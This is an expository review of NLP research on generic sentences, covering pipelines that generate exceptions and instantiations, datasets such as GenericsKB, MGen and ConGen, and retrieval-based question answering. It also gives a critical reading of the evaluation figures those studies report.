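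Without stress, "birds can fly" is about birds, and its exceptions are birds that can't fly. The formula for these exceptions is *K*(*x*) ∧ ¬*r*(*x*, *P*), essentially the earlier formula for principled generics. Stressing the kind, as in "BIRDS can fly", suggests a contrast with other animals, so bats become exceptions. Stressing the property works similarly. "Elephants eat TREES" answers a question about which plants elephants eat, and "elephants eat grasses" gives a competing answer.

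This better justifies the second kind of exception. "Cars have CD players" is an odd reply to someone who simply remarks that cars have radios, but it makes sense in an argument about what cars have for playing music. The revised rules also require an alternative to be neither a subtype nor a supertype of the stressed element, which excludes "stars produce light". Three of the seven templates (2, 3 and 7) have no counterpart in the new system.

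The revision assumes that every generic has exceptions under all three interpretations, but "squares have four sides" has none when no word is stressed, because every square has four sides. People also still struggle to recognize a relevant alternative. When annotators judged exceptions that depend on stress, their agreement (kappa) was 0.405 on whether a sentence answered the same question as the generic, but only 0.259 on whether it named a relevant alternative. One hard case was whether a phone is an alternative to a camera in "cameras are used to take pictures", since most phones contain a camera.

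## Generating and checking exceptions and instantiations

The template for "penguins can't fly" consists of a type of bird, a negated "can" and the word "fly". To fill it, a program has to find a suitable type of bird, such as penguins. For *Penguins Don't Fly*, Allaway and colleagues built a pipeline that looks up types, writes sentences about them and discards the bad ones. It produced 18,859 exemplars for 653 generics from Gen-A-tomic's test data.

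### From a generic to a list of candidates

For "birds can fly", the pipeline would produce the penguin exception like this:

1. A parser splits the sentence into the kind ("birds"), the relation ("can") and the property ("fly").
2. The program collects types of bird from ConceptNet and from GPT-3. ConceptNet also supplies types of flying, such as soaring and gliding, for the templates that need them.
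3. It fills the template to get an opening, "Penguins can't", and puts the generic and a linking word such as "however" in front. It ranks the openings by perplexity and keeps up to ten.
4. GPT-2 XL completes each opening by constrained decoding, which here favours endings that contain "fly", "flying" or another form of the word.
5. The program ranks the completed sentences and keeps at most ten for each template, with no more than two from the same opening.

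The team used GPT-3 as well as ConceptNet because ConceptNet lacks many natural descriptions, such as "young Arctic fox". To get types of an animal, they showed GPT-3 an example that listed five types of bird, including "sparrow" and "sea bird". About four fifths of the pipeline's output uses types from GPT-3.

The decoding method, NeuroLogic A*esque, is related to the one used for Gen-A-tomic, but it also looks three steps ahead to estimate whether an unfinished sentence will satisfy its constraints. For exceptions that name an alternative property, such as "viruses are spread in the air", the constraints forbid words instead of requiring them. Nobody can list every relevant alternative in advance, so the program blocks the original property and its known subtypes so that GPT-2 XL will generate a different property.

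### Two filters

When a language model completes the opening of a sentence, the result can be false, or true but uninformative, such as "Birds can do things". Allaway and colleagues call a sentence viable if it is true and specific enough to be an exemplar, and valid if it also fits the definition of an exception or an instantiation. They trained one RoBERTa classifier for viability and two for validity, one for exceptions and one for instantiations.

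| Stage | Exceptions | Instantiations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 29,962 | 22,806 | 52,768 |
| Classified as viable | about 12,000 | about 16,200 | 28,317 |
| Also classified as valid | 6,297 | 12,562 | 18,859 |

The filters kept 55% of the instantiations but only 21% of the exceptions. This makes sense because a generic describes what usually happens. For "Birds fly," a model that picks a bird at random will more often pick one that flies. On average, each generic ended up with about 10 exceptions and 19 instantiations.

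These totals count decisions made by classifiers rather than people, so they are only as accurate as the classifiers. The next table compares each classifier with a program that always gives the more common answer.

| Classifier | Annotator agreement (kappa) | Test sentences | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 0.53 | 875 | 75.2% | 51% |
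| Validity of exceptions | 0.45 | 88 | 75.0% | 60% |
| Validity of instantiations | 0.40 | 62 | 77.4% | 53% |

All three classifiers beat this simple program, but chance alone could move the two validity scores about 10 percentage points either way, because each is based on only 62 or 88 test sentences. The published accuracies are also the highest that any training run achieved on the test sentences, so they probably overstate how good the final classifiers are. The average run scored 67% for viability, 56% for exceptions and 58% for instantiations, but these averages understate how good the classifiers are because they include runs with badly chosen settings.

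Some of the classifiers' apparent errors were the annotators' mistakes. The exception classifier disagreed with the human label on 22 test sentences, and when Allaway and colleagues reread these, they sided with the classifier on 10. For example, workers had rejected "clocks are synchronized to the time zone" as an exception to "clocks are synchronized to the second". Correcting these labels would raise the accuracy to 86%, and a similar correction would raise the instantiation classifier's to 85%. However, the team describes rereading only the disagreements. A sentence that the workers and the classifier both got wrong would still count as correct, so the revised figures are too high.

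### What people made of the results

Allaway and colleagues then had crowdworkers judge up to five top-ranked exceptions and five top-ranked instantiations for each generic. Three workers judged each sentence, and the team used a statistical method to estimate each worker's reliability and assign a label. For comparison, the team gave GPT-3 three examples of each template and asked it to write exemplars.

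| Share judged valid | Pipeline | GPT-3 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked exception | 0.632 | 0.517 |
| Top five exceptions | 0.616 | 0.563 |
| Top-ranked instantiation | 0.911 | 0.758 |
| Top five instantiations | 0.882 | 0.689 |

If a researcher took the pipeline's top-ranked exception for each of the 653 generics, people would reject about 240 of them, more than a third, compared with about 60 for instantiations. The lower-ranked exceptions are probably no better, and the team didn't evaluate any below fifth place. The instantiations look good enough to use with spot checks, but the exceptions need human review before anyone treats them as facts.

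The overall score for exceptions is also a poor measure of sentences like "penguins can't fly", because only 43 of the 1,385 exceptions use that template. Workers accepted 47% of those 43. Another 1,312 give an alternative property, as in "a chest pain has an emotional or psychological origin", an exception to "a chest pain has a physical cause". The remaining 30 negate a narrower version of the property, as in "sharks don't attack swimmers in the shallows", and workers accepted 30% of them.

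GPT-3 scored higher on both negated templates, with 59% and 52%. Allaway and colleagues explain that it often ignored the template and wrote something easier. They checked its 40 most fluent sentences for each template. For the two negated templates and one of the others, an average of only 2.5 of the 40 had the requested form. This supports their claim that constraints give more control over what a model writes, but it doesn't show that the pipeline is good at producing the most familiar kind of exception.

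The comparison also reflects more than the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The pipeline was given lists of subtypes, most of them from GPT-3, while GPT-3 had to generate its own when writing exemplars. The validity classifiers that ranked both systems' sentences were trained on the pipeline's output.

### Removing parts of the pipeline

To see how much the word constraints contributed, Allaway and colleagues ran ordinary beam search on the same openings. It produced 7,307 distinct sentences, and the classifiers accepted 21.4% of them, or about 1,600 exemplars. The constrained search had produced 52,768, and the classifiers accepted 35.7%, or nearly 19,000.

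They also compared three sources of subtypes.

| Source of subtypes | Sentences generated | Exceptions accepted | Instantiations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 10,496 | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| A smaller language model filling in blanks | 14,809 | 25.2% | 50.7% |
| GPT-3 | 42,272 | 19.5% | 55.4% |

The team concludes that a knowledge base such as ConceptNet doesn't hold enough information to produce exemplars. The table supports this conclusion only in terms of quantity, since GPT-3's subtypes led to four times as many sentences as ConceptNet's. The classifiers accepted a larger share of the exceptions that used ConceptNet's subtypes. ConceptNet is therefore a reasonable starting point for a researcher who wants a small, cleaner set of exceptions, but coverage requires a language model.

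Both experiments use the validity classifiers to count successes. No human judged the sentences from the weaker versions, so the percentages are useful for comparing versions but not for estimating how many sentences are right.

### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is a standard task in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the relation between them. The hypothesis is an entailment if it is very likely to be true given the premise, a contradiction if it is very unlikely to be true, and neutral if the premise doesn't give enough information to decide. Given "all birds can fly", "sparrows can fly" is an entailment, "sparrows can't fly" is a contradiction and "sparrows eat seeds" is neutral.

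The pipeline ordered its sentences by averaging two rankings, one by perplexity and one by the probability an NLI model assigned to "contradiction" (for exceptions) or "entailment" (for instantiations). Allaway and colleagues then tried using the model's labels as a filter, with the generic as the premise and the exemplar as the hypothesis.

| Sentences kept | Top-ranked exception | Top-ranked instantiation |
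|---|---|---|
| All | 0.632 | 0.911 |
| Only "neutral" | 0.569 | 0.906 |
| Only "contradiction" (exceptions) or "entailment" (instantiations) | 0.839 | 0.864 |
| Those labels or "neutral" | 0.638 | 0.913 |

Keeping only exceptions labelled "contradiction" reduced the share of bad top-ranked exceptions from 37% to 16%. This is the largest improvement in the paper, but the team doesn't report how many exceptions the filter removed or how many generics were left without any. The corresponding filter for instantiations made the results slightly worse.

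Allaway and colleagues argue that exceptions should not be labeled "contradiction", because an exception contradicts a generic only if the generic is read as universal. They would label "penguins can't fly" neutral and keep "contradiction" for false statements.

A wrong label from an NLI model can still be a useful signal because of how the team asked people to judge exceptions. Workers judged whether an exception such as "penguins can't fly" contradicted a version of the generic with "all" or "only", such as "all birds can fly" or "mosquitoes drink only blood". The model is given just the bare generic, but if it reads "birds can fly" as "all birds can fly", it makes the same comparison as the workers, so its mistake about generics makes it better at finding exceptions. A model that handled generics as the team recommends would label "penguins can't fly" neutral, and the same filter would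 discard it.

The argument for "neutral" is open to objection because NLI labels depend on what is likely given the premise. Someone who knows nothing about penguins except that they are birds would expect them to fly after reading "birds can fly". For that reader, "penguins can't fly" is unlikely and so meets the definition of a contradiction. The team's label is right only if readers may also use what they know about penguins, so the disagreement is partly about how much background knowledge the task allows.

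Their other complaint about NLI, which is harder to answer, is that the neutral label covers both "penguins cannot fly", which is true, and "Tweety bird can fly", which could be true or false. A program that uses generics needs to treat these differently, because the first is an exception to a default and the second is only a guess.

### The 2024 exemplar set

In 2024 Allaway and colleagues published a much larger set, generated with a new system called ExempliFI. They replaced types with emphasis and gave written instructions to GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) instead of using constrained decoding with GPT-2 XL.

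One of the six instructions, to list types of birds that can fly, produces instantiations of "birds can fly". Default exceptions, such as penguins, are those that apply when no word is stressed. The prompt for these contains the statements that birds can generally fly and that some birds cannot, and GPT-3 then lists the birds that cannot. Another prompt contains the statement that birds sometimes cannot fly, followed by a question about when. GPT-3 responds with temporary circumstances, such as a broken wing or clipped wings, which the earlier pipeline's lists of subtypes rarely covered.

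A program turns each list item into a full sentence using a fixed pattern. Scavenger hunts have no well-known subtypes, so the system generated "a scavenger hunt that is too difficult" as the exception to the generic that a scavenger hunt is a fun way to spend an afternoon. Exceptions that describe a circumstance like this make up about 63% of the ten highest-ranked default exceptions to the animal generics.

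GPT-3.5-Turbo then checks whether each sentence is true. It did badly with bare plurals in early trials, so the system first prompts it to rewrite the sentence in the singular, then prompts it five times to judge whether the result is true and takes the majority answer. "A penguin can't fly" makes the same general claim as "penguins can't fly", so the model was evidently sensitive to the grammar of generics as well as the facts. On 500 human-labelled sentences, 89% of those the model classified as true were true, and it identified 79% of the false ones. Allaway and colleagues warn that it may also reject true statements unlike anything in its training data.

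Default exceptions need no validity filter because, for example, a true sentence saying that a type of bird cannot fly must be an exception to "birds can fly." The team again trained RoBERTa classifiers to do the validity filtering that the other exceptions and the instantiations need.

| Source of the generics | Generics | Default exceptions | Other exceptions | Instantiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
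| *Penguins Don't Fly* | 617 | 2,718 | 6,221 | 8,177 |
| Other Gen-A-tomic test data | 1,010 | 3,392 | 10,867 | 12,825 |
| Animal generics from GenericsKB | 15,028 | 38,614 | 169,005 | 118,016 |
| Total | 16,655 | 44,724 | 186,093 | 139,018 |

The set has 369,835 exemplars and 16,655 generics, and nine in ten of the generics are about animals. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues give the number of generics as the set's size in their survey of datasets.

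Only 12% of the exemplars are default exceptions. Most of the other exceptions are not ordinary counterexamples. For "moose have winter coats", they include "rabbits have winter coats", which is relevant only if a speaker stresses "moose", and "moose have hooves", which is relevant only if the speaker stresses "winter coats". A knowledge base that needs to record where generics fail should use only the default exceptions, which exist for 10,488 of the 15,028 animal generics.

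### Why the precision figures changed

For the new evaluation, Allaway and colleagues presented each pair as a debate. One student asserted the generic, another replied with the exemplar, and workers decided whether the reply supported or countered the claim. The researchers also repeated the evaluation with the questions from 2023.

| Share judged valid | 2023 pipeline | GPT-3 with examples | 2024 system |
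|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked exception, new questions | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| All evaluated default exceptions, new questions | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Top-ranked instantiation, new questions | 0.927 | 0.781 | 0.917 |
| Top-ranked exception, 2023 questions | 0.585 | 0.661 | 0.670 |
| Top-ranked instantiation, 2023 questions | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.617 |

The improvement in default exceptions is too large to be explained by a few chance judgments. Workers accepted only about one in five of the 2023 pipeline's default exceptions, which confirms the weakness in the earlier template scores. The exact value of 0.94 is less certain. The new-question results cover 96 generics for which all three systems had produced five exceptions and five instantiations, a criterion that probably excluded the hardest generics. Agreement between workers was also low, with a kappa of 0.32 for default exceptions.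 The team acknowledges that any tendency among workers to accept default exceptions would favour the 2024 system, which produces more of them.

Judged by the 2023 questions, the new system's top-ranked exceptions were hardly better than GPT-3's. This is partly because some poor exceptions pass those questions. "Hockey can be a lot more than that" counted as an exception to "hockey is a game" because it contradicts "hockey is only a game", although it names no alternative to a game. Also, exceptions like "bats can fly", for a stressed "BIRDS can fly", would all fail the 2023 questions, and only the 2024 system was designed to produce them.

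The instantiation scores are more worrying. In 2023, workers accepted 91% of the first pipeline's top-ranked instantiations. A year later, the acceptance rate was 54% in a separate set of judgments, which used the same questions on a sample from the same system. Allaway and colleagues suggest that the task was too difficult, and the low agreement between workers (a kappa of 0.19) supports this explanation. Neither figure is a settled measure of accuracy, so it would be sensible to have a fresh sample checked for the intended use.

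### Sets built with newer models

Allaway and colleagues tried GPT-3.5-Turbo as a generator on eight generics. It followed the requested forms better than GPT-3 but usually failed to give default exceptions. For the generic about scavenger hunts, it generated "some people may not find scavenger hunts enjoyable". This is sensible but doesn't name a type of scavenger hunt that isn't fun. The trial used the 2023 prompts with worked examples rather than ExempliFI's more explicit instructions, so it can't show which model is better at the task.

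Nobody seems to have used a model from 2025 or 2026 to build a direct replacement for the 2024 set. Researchers have mostly turned to test questions that involve exceptions. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) reuses the 2023 exemplars and adds 260 constructed pairs. *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) presents about 95,000 questions on whether a subtype inherits a property from its parent type, such as whether penguins inherit flight from birds. The most recent generated benchmark, *DERELAB* (2026), covers default reasoning and chains of inheritance in ten domains, including animals, plants, tools, food and infrastructure.

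Kirkpatrick and Sterken built a smaller question bank covering 21 patterns of inference. For each pattern, they wrote one sample question, such as whether "dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog" make it reasonable to infer that David has a tail, and used the language model Claude 2 to help produce 19 more. The resulting 420 basic questions were few enough for them to review all of the model's drafts by hand.

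## What the collections cover and leave out

Besides GenericsKB, Gen-A-tomic, MGen and the exemplar sets, researchers use three smaller datasets. *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ralethe and Buys, 2022) uses 75,002 sentences about animals from GenericsKB. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConGen, a hand-checked collection of real sentences with their surrounding text. *Quantifying Generalizations* (Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi, 2024) pairs short sentences with suitable quantifiers, such as "most" for "clocks are round".

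| Collection | Size | Origin | Context | Quantifiers | Paired exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericsKB-Best | 1,020,868 sentences | 76% natural, 24% from databases | nearby sentences, for part of the set | 12 | none |
| Gen-A-tomic | over 8 million sentences | synthetic | none | 3 | none |
| MGen | 4,146,760 sentences | natural | whole document | 11 | none |
| ConGen | 2,873 sentences | natural | whole document | 3 | none |
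| Animal generics of Ralethe and Buys | 75,002 sentences | natural, a fifth of them edited | none | removed | none |
| 2023 exemplar set | 653 generics, 18,859 exemplars | synthetic | none | none | 6,297 |
| 2024 exemplar set | 16,655 generics, 369,835 exemplars | mixed generics, synthetic exemplars | none | none | 230,817 |
| Test set of Collacciani and colleagues | 1,837 sentences | written for research | none | 5, as labels | none |

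Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues published a similar table with MGen, and most of its figures match the original papers. The table lists 2,872 sentences for ConGen, which is one too few, and 13 quantifiers for GenericsKB-Best, although the accompanying text names only 12. The text also swaps two digits in the size of the Collacciani set, giving it as 1,873.

### What the totals include

Only 970 of ConGen's 2,873 sentences are generics. The other 1,903 have "all", "most" or "some".

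Ralethe and Buys built two of their three groups of animal sentences, 14,634 sentences in all, to test whether models confuse generics with universal claims. For properties that only a minority of a kind has, they searched GenericsKB for sentences with "some", "few" or a word such as "male", "female" or "young", and deleted that word, so "male lions have manes" became "lions have manes". For majority properties, they did the same with "all", "every", "most" and "many".

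This works for lions because people accept the shorter sentence, but "some birds are flightless" would become "birds are flightless", which is false. These two groups are therefore worth checking first for anyone who wants true generics.

About a third of the sentences in the Collacciani set (620) are implausible or impossible without a quantifier. For example, "Unicycles clean dishes" is labeled "no", and "Smugglers transport umbrellas" is labeled "few". These sentences are useful contrasts, but they aren't exceptions to other generics in the set.

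The labels in that set also come from two sources. For 1,097 sentences, Collacciani and colleagues used concept-feature pairs for which three earlier annotators had all chosen the same quantifier. They assigned the other 740 labels themselves, based on how earlier researchers had constructed or rated the sentences. Requiring all three annotators to agree gives clean labels but removes the sentences people disagree about, which are often the hardest generics to interpret.

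### Length and context

Linguists and philosophers tend to discuss very short generics, such as "cats have whiskers". Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues found that the generics in MGen are much longer.

| Sentences | Average words | Median words |
|---|---|---|
| Collacciani test set | 3.73 | 3 |
| Natural sentences in GenericsKB-Best | 9.66 | 10 |
| Generics in MGen | 16.65 | 15 |
| All sentences in a sample of MGen's documents | 24.75 | 21 |

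GenericsKB's average sentence length is partly due to its 100-character limit, which allows only about 17 words of ordinary English. MGen's average may overstate the length of the generics themselves, because it covers the whole sentence even when only the first clause is generic. For example, one of the five sentences that Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues use to introduce MGen is about the antioxidants in cucumbers, but it runs on into a second sentence about muscle cramps. The safest conclusion is that sentences that start with a generic are often long.

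Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues suggest that such long and technical sentences are hard to reconcile with theories that link generics to fast, intuitive thinking, including Leslie's. The sentences are weak evidence against those theories, since a person can form a generalization quickly and still take a long time to word it. A better test would be whether people judge technical generics, such as "Colexification networks encode affective meaning", differently from simple ones.

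MGen's context documents average over 5,000 words, but a reader often needs much less. ConGen includes "Swimmers have long torsos" from a Reddit discussion that compares the swimmer Michael Phelps with an Olympic runner. One neighbouring sentence is enough to show that the writer probably means competitive swimmers, not everyone who swims. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues found that language models identified generics noticeably better when given only about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of preceding text, roughly one sentence. A whole document is more useful when the important information is far from the generic, such as in the page title.

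### How often people appear

"People" is the most frequent word in MGen's generics, leaving aside function words such as "the". It occurs 200,946 times in about 3.2 million sentences, or roughly once in every 16. "Women", "children", "patients" and "men" are also among the 50 most frequent words. In the natural part of GenericsKB-Best, "people" comes fourth, after "also", "water" and "one".

MGen's sentences are longer, so comparing by word is fairer. "People" occurs about 3,800 times per million words in MGen and 2,200 times in GenericsKB-Best, with each collection's total words estimated by multiplying its number of sentences by their average length. Some of this gap probably comes from how the teams chose sentences. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues had their annotators reject statements about people, while MGen's plural-subject rule excludes sentences about water and other substances.

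Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues conclude that speakers use generics most often to generalize about people. The word count supports this only indirectly, because it includes "people" anywhere in a sentence, even in "Trees give people shade," which is about trees. Counting grammatical subjects would test the conclusion more directly.

They also compare the generics with 100,000 of MGen's context documents, where "people" isn't among the 50 most frequent words. They say it is almost 60 times less common there than "also", which occurs 942,208 times. Their printed count for "people", "16,5384", has a misplaced comma. If the number is 165,384, "also" is about 6 times as common. A ratio near 60 would require about 16,500 occurrences, or roughly one in every 30,000 words, which seems too rare for a collection with so many web pages.

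Even with the right number, the comparison would partly reflect the kinds of document in the sample. "Figure", "fig" and "al." are among the sample's most frequent words, so academic papers evidently supply much of the text, and there is little reason to mention people in many papers. Comparing generics with other sentences from the same documents, separately for websites and papers, would remove most of this problem.

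### Which collection is the most diverse

A collection can contain millions of sentences and still repeat the same few facts. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues measured diversity in three ways. In the easiest to interpret, a program reduces each sentence to the dictionary forms of its main verb and the head nouns of its subject and object. For a sentence about bees in the forests of Catalonia feeding on lavender flowers, it records "bee", "feed" and "flower". The program ignores later clauses, so long sentences get no advantage.

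The team applied this to 200,000 sentences from each collection and counted the different words in each position.

| Collection | Subjects | Verbs | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGen | 18,836 | 7,131 | 15,935 |
| GenericsKB-Best, natural sentences only | 14,445 | 5,133 | 11,548 |
| Gen-A-tomic | 12,120 | 3,909 | 11,093 |

The other two measures, which count distinct sequences of words and compare the meanings of sentences, give the same ranking. MGen's lead is probably real, although misspellings and parsing errors in web text can also raise the count of different words. The team takes the result as evidence that its classifier recognizes a wide range of generics, but sentences the classifier accepted by mistake would also increase the diversity.

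Bhagavatula and colleagues had earlier reported that Gen-A-tomic was more diverse than GenericsKB, the opposite of the ranking here. They used a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them and later catches a second sample. If few of the second sample have marks, the lake probably holds many fish. The Chapman estimator turns this into a number:

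N = (M + 1)(C + 1) / (R + 1) − 1

Here M is the number marked in the first catch, C is the size of the second catch, and R is the number in the second catch that are already marked. For generics, a sentence in the second sample counts as recaptured if its wording closely matches a sentence in the first. Two samples of 50 sentences each about the same concept would give an estimate of about 519 distinct sentences if there were 4 matches, and about 103 if there were 24.

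By this method, Gen-A-tomic had at least three times as many distinct generics per concept as GenericsKB. The two rankings are compatible because Gen-A-tomic has many sentences about each of its concepts, while GenericsKB has fewer about each but a wider range of subjects and verbs. Gen-A-tomic is therefore the better source for a researcher who wants a hundred claims about board games, and MGen is better for studying the range of things people generalize about.

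### Generics about social groups

Allaway and colleagues left generics about groups of people, such as nationalities and professions, out of the 2023 exemplar set. Replacing "birds" with a subtype such as "owls" is harmless, but the same kind of replacement in "People go to jail for crimes" could produce a sentence that singles out Black people and repeats a racist stereotype.

They also explain that a good exception to a generic about people may have to respond to something the speaker only implied. For example, "Girls wear dresses" can suggest that only girls do, and a useful reply is "Boys wear dresses, too". The 2023 system couldn't produce this reply because its exceptions had to be about the kind named in the generic, in this case girls. The 2024 system allows such exceptions, but nearly all its generics are about animals.

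Leaving these generics out was sensible because more than a third of the system's top-ranked exceptions were wrong. But it means researchers can't use the 2023 exemplars to test whether a method that handles penguins also works for claims about nurses or immigrants, where a missing exception can do more harm. A small set of exemplars written and checked by hand would avoid the risks of automatic generation.

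The large collections contain generics about social groups but don't list exceptions to them or label stereotypes. MGen includes both the factual "Filipinos of Hispanic ancestry form a minority in the Philippine population" and the insult "Democrats are control freaks". Bhagavatula and colleagues used Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgments, to look for undesirable statements in their system's output, and estimated that about 1.3% might be unacceptable. If that rate holds for the filtered corpus, Gen-A-tomic contains more than 100,000 such statements. The estimate covers inaccurate and overly restrictive claims as well as toxic ones, so it doesn't measure stereotypes alone.

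Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues built a separate set of 504 stereotypes. They took negative stereotypes about real groups from Social Bias Frames, a collection of offensive posts annotated with what each one implies, and generated positive ones based on different groups' traditions and cultures. They also paired made-up groups with good and bad traits, as in "corriards are warm and hospitable". No model can have learned a stereotype about corriards, so any difference in how it handles the good and bad claims must come from the traits or the wording.

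Each stereotype has three wordings, as in "Catalans are lovely", "Catalan people are lovely" and "people who are Catalan are lovely". Researchers can use these to test whether describing the group less directly changes how broadly a model interprets the claim. The real negative examples come from a source based on American Twitter, so they mostly reflect American and other Western prejudices.

### Languages other than English

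All the collections in the opening table are in English, and MGen and ConGen contain only sentences with bare plural subjects. Their methods are hard to apply to the many languages that have no bare plural. French, for example, uses an article in "les tigres ont des rayures" ("tigers have stripes"), and the same words can also refer to particular tigers. A program that searched for French generics would need different grammatical rules and would probably depend more on context.

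Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues list one collection in another language, 170 Norwegian generics that Anna Kurek-Przybilski and a colleague collected by hand from encyclopedias in 2022. These come with context but are too few to train a classifier.

Ralethe and Buys present a much larger resource in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Augmentation for Mitigating Generic Overgeneralization in Multilingual Language Models*. They translated their animal generics into four South African languages with Google Translate, then checked 200 sentences in each language by hand.

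| Language | Accurate translations | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 88% | wrong agreement in "Young elephants play in water" |
| isiXhosa | 89% | "Lions hunt at night" could refer to specific lions |
| Sepedi | 91% | "Birds migrate seasonally" lost its habitual meaning |
| SeSotho | 93% | "Cats are independent" became "These cats are independent" |

Between 7% and 12% of the sampled translations were wrong. If the samples are typical, that is about 5,000 to 9,000 sentences per language. Three of the four example errors are especially serious because they weaken or remove the generic meaning that the data are supposed to test. The SeSotho sentence makes a claim about particular cats, so a model that reads it that way has understood it correctly.

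Ralethe and Buys translated the English data because they knew of no suitable datasets in isiZulu or Sepedi and wanted the same content in each language. This makes it easier to compare how models handle a sentence across languages. However, the translations can't show which generics speakers of isiZulu or Sepedi use. They also keep the choices made in building the English data, including deleting quantifiers.

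### Sentences that models may already have seen

MGen's text comes from corpora that developers commonly use to train language models, so Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues warn that any test of a model's performance on it would be compromised. They present MGen instead as a resource for studying language. Measurements of the text itself, such as word counts and sentence lengths, don't depend on a model's training data.

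The problem is easiest to see in tests that use surprisal, which is higher for words to which a model assigns lower probability. Suppose a researcher compares "Car seats save lives", a sentence from MGen, with "Most car seats save lives". A model that memorized the first sentence during training will assign "lives" a high probability there and perhaps a lower one in the second sentence. The difference would look like evidence that the model treats the generic as a better fit than the quantified sentence, but it may only reflect memorization.

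Most of ConGen's sentences come from Dolma, a large web corpus that may overlap with the training data of the models Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues tested. To guard against this, they added 685 sentences from Reddit comments written in 2024, which those models hadn't seen. This newer part is small, with 411 generics but only 71 sentences with "all" and 45 with "some", so it is a much better check on the results for generics than on those for quantifiers.

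This protection is also temporary, because newer models may have trained on Reddit comments from 2024 or on ConGen itself, which is public. Researchers who want to test a current model need sentences written after its training data ends, or generics about invented kinds such as corriards. Invented kinds are safer but allow only a narrower test, since nobody has background knowledge about them.

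## Using generics as knowledge for question answering and model training

Researchers collected generics partly so that question-answering programs could look up facts in them. A retrieval system searches a corpus for sentences relevant to a question, then gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can use these sentences as well as what it learned in training.

*QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2019) shows how much retrieved sentences can help a model answer questions. QASC is a set of multiple-choice questions about school science, each written by combining two facts. On an early version with four choices per question, a BERT model got 63.3% right without any retrieved sentences, 78.2% after a simple search and 86.4% after a two-step search. The conditions favoured retrieval because the corpus was certain to contain both facts behind each question.

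### How a two-step search builds an explanation

A simple search looks for sentences that share words with the question and a possible answer. It often misses one of the two facts, because the idea that connects them may appear in neither the question nor the answer. Khot and colleagues designed their search to find that connecting idea:

1. Search with the words of the question and one answer choice, and keep the 20 best sentences.
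2. For each of these, find up to four more sentences. Each must contain a word that is new in the first sentence and a word from the question or answer that the first sentence lacks.
3. Drop any pair that doesn't overlap with both the question and the answer.
4. Rank the remaining pairs by their combined search scores and keep the top sentences.

For example, Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues give the question "What can cause a forest fire?" with the answer "storms". The first step could find "Storms can produce lightning", which contains the answer and introduces the word "lightning". The second step then searches for a sentence that contains "lightning" and a word not yet covered, such as "fire". "Lightning can start fires" meets both conditions, and the two sentences together explain the answer.

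The search returned both original facts among its top ten sentences for 44.4% of the QASC questions, compared with 2.9% for a simple search. The language model then scores each answer choice separately, given the question and the retrieved sentences, and selects the choice with the highest score.

### GenericsKB on OpenBookQA

In 2020 Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues used this system to test whether searching a corpus of generics worked better than searching a larger, more mixed one. They kept the same reader and changed only the corpus. Their questions came from OpenBookQA, a four-choice science test introduced in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018). One question asks what could lower a body's temperature, and the answer is "fluid spreads from pores", which describes sweating.

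| Corpus | Sentences | Score | Correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASC corpus | 17 million | 0.660 | 330 |
| GenericsKB | 3.4 million | 0.632 | 316 |
| GenericsKB-Best | 1 million | 0.678 | 339 |

GenericsKB-Best scored slightly higher than a corpus 17 times its size, but the difference is only nine questions. A score near 0.67 on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because every corpus was tested on the same questions, but the paper reports no repeated runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that discarding most of the text did little or no harm.

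The two larger corpora probably come from much the same web pages. Khot and colleagues filtered theirs from 281 gigabytes of web documents used in earlier work by Peter Clark and others, and GenericsKB's main source is a 280-gigabyte web crawl used in the same work. If the sources do overlap this much, the experiment mostly compares different ways of filtering those pages.

The last-place result for full GenericsKB is harder to explain. GenericsKB-Best leaves out low-scoring sentences, which should give the search fewer chances to go wrong. But it also adds about 246,000 sentences synthesized from databases. Many of these sentences state what category something belongs to, which makes them useful links in a two-step search. The team didn't test the filtered sentences without the synthesized ones, so either change could have produced the improvement.

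QASC provides better evidence that a larger corpus can hurt performance. Khot and colleagues added the 14 million sentences of the ARC corpus to their own 17 million and tested the original and combined corpora on the final, eight-choice questions.

| Search | 17 million sentences | 31 million sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 53.2% | 57.0% |
| Two steps | 67.0% | 58.3% |

With one search step, the larger corpus helped, presumably because it was more likely to contain a single sentence that answered the question. With two steps, it lowered the score by almost 9 points. Khot and colleagues suggest that a larger and noisier corpus is more likely to misdirect the second search, so a clean corpus matters most when a system has to combine facts.

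### The quality of the explanations

Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues also compared the pairs of sentences that the search found for correct answers.

| Questions | QASC corpus | GenericsKB-Best |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| QASC | 0.66 | 0.79 |

These differences are much larger than the one in question-answering scores. In one failure from the mixed corpus, the question was "What do vehicles transport?" and the answer was "people". The explanation paired the garbled sentence "What to say what vehicle to use" with a remark that people now say it is time to leave. This pair passes a word-overlap test because one sentence contains "vehicle", the other contains "people" and both contain "say", but it doesn't explain the answer. The explanation from GenericsKB-Best was "A vehicle is transport" and "Transportation is used for moving people".

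The better explanation may come partly from a database. GenericsKB's extraction rules reject sentences that begin with "a", so "A vehicle is transport" was probably synthesized.

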